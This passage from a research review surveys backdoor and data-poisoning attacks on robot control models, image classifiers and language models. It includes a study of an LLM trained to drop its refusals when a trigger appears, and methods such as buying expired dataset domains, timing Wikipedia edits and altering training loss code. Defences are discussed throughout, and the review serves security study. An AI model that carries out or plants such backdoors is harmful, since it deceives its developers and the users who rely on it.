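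The triggers are ordinary details, such as a cup standing upside down. With the cup as the trigger and a small constant error added to each movement, the robot failed 64% to 100% of simulated tasks, depending on the task group. Without the trigger, it completed 83% to 99%, close to the original model's results. In one group, a cup standing upright or lying on its side led to failure only about 10% of the time. BadVLA's method, which An and colleagues adapted to π0, caused failure in 11% to 69% of tasks with the upside-down cup.

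These results all come from simulation. An and colleagues also show pictures of the attack on a real Franka arm, but their main results table covers only LIBERO. The backdoor still worked more than half the time after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data.

### A trigger under the robot's feet

In *STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), the trigger is the pattern of forces on a four-legged robot's feet as it walks over a patch of small stones or low spikes. A person might see the stones, but the trigger reaches the model through the force sensors, so checking the camera images would miss it.

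The attack targets a vision-language model that picks the next point for the robot to walk to. Separate software moves the legs, so it isn't strictly a VLA model. The attacker adds false examples to the model's fine-tuning data, each labeled with the chosen point. After the robot crosses the stones, the backdoored model picks points that lead towards a blue cylinder, which represents a person.

Walking produces many irregular forces, for example when the robot stumbles or brushes against a wall. Zhang and colleagues therefore included 1,311 examples of such events with harmless labels, along with 1,251 of normal walking and 124 of the real trigger.

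In a test on recorded inputs, the model headed for the cylinder in 61 of 80 cases with the trigger, 6 of 80 with other irregular forces and 1 of 80 with normal walking. Zhang and colleagues argue that the success rate could be higher over a whole walk, because the robot takes several readings as it crosses the patch. By the same reasoning, false alarms also become more likely with repeated stumbles. If each stumble has a 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, ten independent stumbles have a 54% chance of activating it at least once.

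The 124 trigger examples make up 4.6% of the data collected, but the training procedure repeated each of them six times, which raised their share to 30%. An attacker who only adds data would have to supply the copies. It's also unclear where the 80 supposedly unseen trigger cases in the test came from, because the 744 attack examples used in training equal all 124 repeated six times.

Zhang and colleagues used only a simulated robot. They let it walk towards the cylinder in a few demonstrations but give no success rate for them, and they note that real sensors and terrain would add noise.

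### Could an inspector notice a false movement?

A wrong movement in a robot's training data is harder to spot than a wrong label on an image, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A recorded movement is a long list of numbers, and there is often no single correct version to check it against, because two people will open the same drawer in slightly different ways. The datasets can also be very large. OpenVLA's training data contains 970,000 real demonstrations. If each lasted half a minute, like Guo and colleagues' recordings, watching them all would take about 8,000 hours.

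Watching might not help anyway. If the attacker edits only the numbers, the video still shows the arm putting the block in the bin.

A computer can check each recorded movement against the joint positions recorded before and after it, which it can't do for names on photographs. Suppose a joint is at 40 degrees, the recorded movement is +2 and the next position is 42. If the attacker reverses the movement to −2 and leaves the positions alone, the next position should have been 38. A short program could find this contradiction in every poisoned demonstration without knowing anything about the trigger. Guo and colleagues did not test such a check. To pass it, the attacker would also have to change the later positions, which would then disagree with the video.

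A defender can also detect the attack from the finished model's behaviour. Syeda and Elmahallawy compared the movements that the State Backdoor model produced with and without the trigger, and they differed so much that a simple statistical test flagged the attack on both collections. This comparison requires some triggered movements, so it is more useful for monitoring a robot at work than for checking a model before use.

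Smaller changes to a robot's movements are harder to detect. An and colleagues tried a filter that rejects any movement ending more than ten centimetres from the target. It cut the success rate of an attack that sends the arm to a fixed position from 100% to 17.8%. An attack that only shifted each movement slightly still succeeded 82.2% of the time, since missing a cup by a few centimetres is enough to fail the task. *SilentDrift* (2026) describes an attack that supplies similarly subtle false movements, adding a smooth deviation at only a few key moments of a demonstration, which an inspector could easily mistake for an unsteady hand.

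## How much data and what other access the attacker needs

Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of their robot demonstrations, while Chen and colleagues needed to poison only about 0.01% of a face dataset. The 2020 comparison has no category for the amount of poisoned data. It also doesn't cover how the attacker gets access to the training data, or whether the attacker could tamper with the labels or the training code instead.

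### One set of images, two poisoning rates

In Li and colleagues' lamp simulation, 20 striped images could make up half of the victim's 40 images but only about 0.5% of the 4,200 images of all 105 people in the system. If $N_p$ is the number of poisoned images, $N_t$ the size of the target class and $N$ the size of the whole set, then

$$\frac{N_p}{N_t} = \frac{N_p}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{N_t}$$

Here $N/N_t$ is 105, so the 20 images' share of the class is 105 times their share of the dataset. If the system grew to 1,050 people, the 20 images would still be half of the class but only 0.05% of the dataset.

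The size of the target class also limits attackers who keep the labels correct, because they can alter only the target's images. One per cent of this dataset is 42 images, but the target has only 40. Attackers who falsify labels can take images from the other 104 people.

Even a clearly stated poisoning percentage is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images in training sets of different sizes, so larger sets contained more poisoned images. The success rates of the four attacks they tried followed no consistent trend as the sets grew.

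### 250 documents for a small or a large language model

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, following a common rule of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger.

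Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, this is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

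With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison the same percentage of the training text for every model, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

One possible reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them lengthens the first sum in the poisoned training objective without conflicting with the second. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

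The main experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because model size and the amount of text mostly grew together. A fine-tuning experiment better isolates the effect of the amount of clean data. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight chat model Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same pattern held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

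In another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch (the group of examples processed before each change to the weights). Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. They expect this clustering to matter little in a real attack, where the poisoned examples would be thinly scattered.

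Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Zhang and colleagues had found that some backdoors did survive it, but in models of at most 7 billion weights. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model carry out a particular series of actions might need more examples. The figure of 250 does not apply to image classifiers, where successful attacks have used from one image to several hundred.

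### How outsiders can alter public datasets

An attacker still has to get the poisoned data into someone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could do this without breaking into any computer.

Publishers of large image collections often can't distribute the images because of storage, privacy or copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the images. Some of the websites later close and their domain names expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a different image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive it.

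| Collection | Released | Images at expired domains (%) | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48 | at least 0.32 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51 | at least 0.61 |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 3.70 | at least 0.17 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71 | at least 0.05 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51 | at least 0.10 |

PubFig, which several of the face experiments used, has about 60,000 images, so 0.32% of it is roughly 190 images. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even new datasets are exposed, because they take so long to compile. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

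Someone who buys an expired domain controls the images at its addresses but not their labels, which are fixed in the published list. The buyer can still make a label false by replacing the image. For example, if the list gives an actor's name for an address, the buyer can put a photograph of a stranger in sunglasses there. Under the 2020 comparison, this would presumably count as label poisoning, even though the attacker doesn't edit any labels. The buyer can only target people whose images happen to be at expired addresses.

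Carlini and colleagues bought domains from each of ten collections, logged the requests sent to them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images. They found no evidence of earlier attacks in the two collections they checked.

They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, they made the model misclassify a chosen image. This attack had no trigger, so it is better evidence that such small changes affect a model than that they plant a backdoor.

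An attacker can alter Wikipedia's text without buying anything. Developers train their models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but the edit stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They don't expect anyone to reach that figure, since Wikipedia limits and blocks suspicious accounts, but 250 documents would be a tiny fraction of those articles.

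According to a later revision of the paper, the publishers of six of the collections responded by adding a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download tool also gained an option to check these hashes. But three large collections that appeared in 2023, after the paper's first version, had no hashes.

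Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has saved in a new format. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would discard 62% of the images still online. It would also accept any image already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order or holding each copy back while editors review recent changes. They estimated that holding copies back for one day instead of five minutes would reduce the vandalism in them by 80%.

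### Changing the data, the model or the code

Checking the training data can't stop an attacker who tampers with something else. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) introduce an attack that changes the code used to train the model, which they distinguish from attacks on the training data and on the model itself.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker can see | What an inspection of the stored training data would find |
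|---|---|---|
| Training data | At least the examples they supply | The poisoned examples, if they stand out |
| Model | The weights, and often the whole training process | Nothing, if the victim receives only the weights |
| Training code | Neither the victim's data nor the finished model | Nothing, because the poisoned examples exist only during training |

Companies build their training programs partly from shared code, which many people contribute to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker alters the part that calculates the loss. The victim then trains on clean data, but the altered code makes copies of the inputs, adds the trigger and a false label to each, and includes them in the calculation:

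$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\, \ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The difficulty is choosing $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does badly at its ordinary task. An attacker who trains the model can try several values, but this attacker never sees the results, so the code has to find the values during training. It looks for non-negative values that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible.

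Suppose the model has two weights, and the gradients are (4, 0) for the main task and (0, 2) for the backdoor. The solution is $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.8$, which gives a combined gradient of (0.8, 1.6). A small step against this gradient lowers both losses by the same amount.

The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely network designs, but not the victim's weights. So the answer under "Knowledge of DNN" would probably be "No", even though the attacker influences every training step. The answer under "Label poisoning" would be "Yes", but nobody could find the false labels by looking through the database.

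Some of these backdoors don't require the attacker to tamper with the input either. In one example, a model classifies a film review as positive whenever the review mentions a certain name, so anyone who writes the name activates the backdoor. Such backdoors are an exception to Vassilev and colleagues' description of backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training data and the later inputs.

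A developer who reads the altered code could discover the attack, and the extra calculations slow training. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three popular code collections checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value.

### An attacker who can change only labels

Companies often pay outside workers to label their images. These workers control the labels but not the images, the reverse of someone who buys an expired domain. A worker can plant a backdoor by changing labels, even though the trigger never appears in the training data.

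*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using edited images, and records how its weights change. The attacker then calculates labels for the unedited images that would change the weights in nearly the same way, and falsifies the labels for which the calculation most strongly favours a wrong class. Dao and colleagues' parameter matching uses a similar calculation to adjust pixels instead of labels.

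With 1,000 false labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, a wave pattern like Barni and colleagues' triggered the backdoor 99.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. This can work partly because some photographs resemble the trigger by chance, as a picture of a fence resembles stripes. Jha and colleagues also tried relabelling the images most similar to the trigger, but that was less effective than calculating the labels.

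The same idea defeats a possible defence, in which the owner trains a new network on clean images using a suspect network's answers as labels. This defence stopped an ordinary backdoor, which worked 99.8% of the time in the suspect network but only 0.2% of the time in the new one. But Jha and colleagues passed a backdoor on to the new network by choosing the suspect network's answers to carry it.

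A label-only attacker can also look for a trigger that the images already contain. An early version of this attack relabelled pictures that contained a certain combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker can't add the trigger to an image at will.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (AAAI 2026), by Xu, Yang and colleagues (not the team behind the laser attack), addresses this objection. The attacker trains an image generator to find a feature that some training images already have, that a network can easily detect and that has little to do with the classes. In the paper's illustration, the feature is the background colour. The attacker then relabels the images that show the feature most clearly,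 and later triggers the backdoor by having the generator redraw an image with the feature in it.

On average across six datasets, poisoning 0.5% of the data made the attack succeed 92.1% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. An earlier method poisoned 10% of the data, succeeded 50.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. Some loss is hard to avoid because a feature that occurs naturally in the training images also occurs in ordinary test images. If 0.5% of the test images have the feature and the network assigns them all to the target class, accuracy falls by up to 0.5 points.

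The attacker needs access to only some of the training data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack still worked 90.3% of the time. The attack's final step needs a digital image. A person could arrange a coloured background in front of a camera, but the published tests used generated pictures.

The paper's definition of the poisoning rate changed between versions. The conference version divides the number of relabelled images by the size of the whole training set, while a later revision (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the number of images outside the target class. For CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% is 250 images by the first definition and 225 by the second. The gap would be much larger if the target class held half of the data.

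### What practitioners say about access

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people working with AI in industry who could access their data and models. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% said outsiders could access it. A typical backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished system, and only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders both.

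These figures cover only direct access, not poison that arrives through public sources. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but about 42% used some, and a tenth took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could poison the training data of a company that uses public sources through an expired domain, without any access to the company's database.

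Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can alter more of the training data than is realistic. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents take that much of their data from public sources. This is a fair criticism of Wenger and colleagues' main test, which sometimes poisoned a quarter of the data or more. It applies less to attacks that need only a few dozen images. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found, a company that takes even 1% of a very large dataset from the web may already be exposed.

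Altered models may be the more realistic threat, since 48.1% of the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, a practice that the trojaning and latent backdoor attacks exploit.

The survey probably understates access by insiders and passers-by, which matters for physical attacks. Insiders, such as the employee in Chen and colleagues' example, don't count as outsiders. A company that lets nobody submit images to its system may still point a camera at a public road or an office door, where anyone can present a trigger. A respondent asked who can query the model might not think of passers-by.

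The sample also has limits. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and social media, and a quarter of the respondents left at least one of the main questions about access unanswered. Fewer than one in ten worked for car makers or their suppliers, so the averages may not describe the companies that build traffic-sign recognition.

### Why success rates from different tests can't be ranked

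An attack with a 95% success rate isn't necessarily better than one with 60%, because researchers choose their own networks, datasets and limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues demonstrated this by re-creating published experiments and then changing one condition at a time. They ran each test 100 times with randomly chosen images and classes.

Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded in 86% of trials under conditions close to the original ones, but in 1% in a standardised CIFAR-10 test with the same number of poisoned images, 500. The standardised test halved the permitted change to each pixel, used different networks, and trained them on randomly cropped and flipped images. The success rate of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack fell from 69% to as low as 18% when only the victim's network changed.

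The 1% doesn't reflect the attack's full strength either, because the standardised test allowed only one patch, while Turner and colleagues used four to withstand cropping and flipping.

How attacks rank by success rate depends on the test. One attack makes a network misclassify a single chosen image without using a trigger. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and the owner retrained only its last layer, but 8.5% of the time on networks the attacker did not know. When the owner trained the whole network from scratch, it succeeded 2.3% of the time, while another attack succeeded 26% of the time.

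Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore published a benchmark that fixes the datasets, the number of poisoned images, the size of the patch and the permitted pixel changes. It picks the images at random but gives every attack the same ones, and it tests attackers who know the network separately from those who don't.

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a newer shared benchmark, to compare label-only attacks on six datasets with the same default network. Jha and colleagues' attack often reduced accuracy by more than 8 points on average when it exceeded a 50% success rate, whereas its own paper reported 99.4% success. Part of the difference comes from the harder datasets. The attack also depends heavily on whether the attacker's network has the same design as the victim's, so Xu and colleagues report results for both cases. A shared benchmark makes such choices visible but doesn't establish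 which case is realistic.

Both comparisons use image files. A fair ranking of physical triggers would also have to keep the camera, lighting, distances and number of people the same, but the studies of lamps, glasses and lasers each used their own setup.
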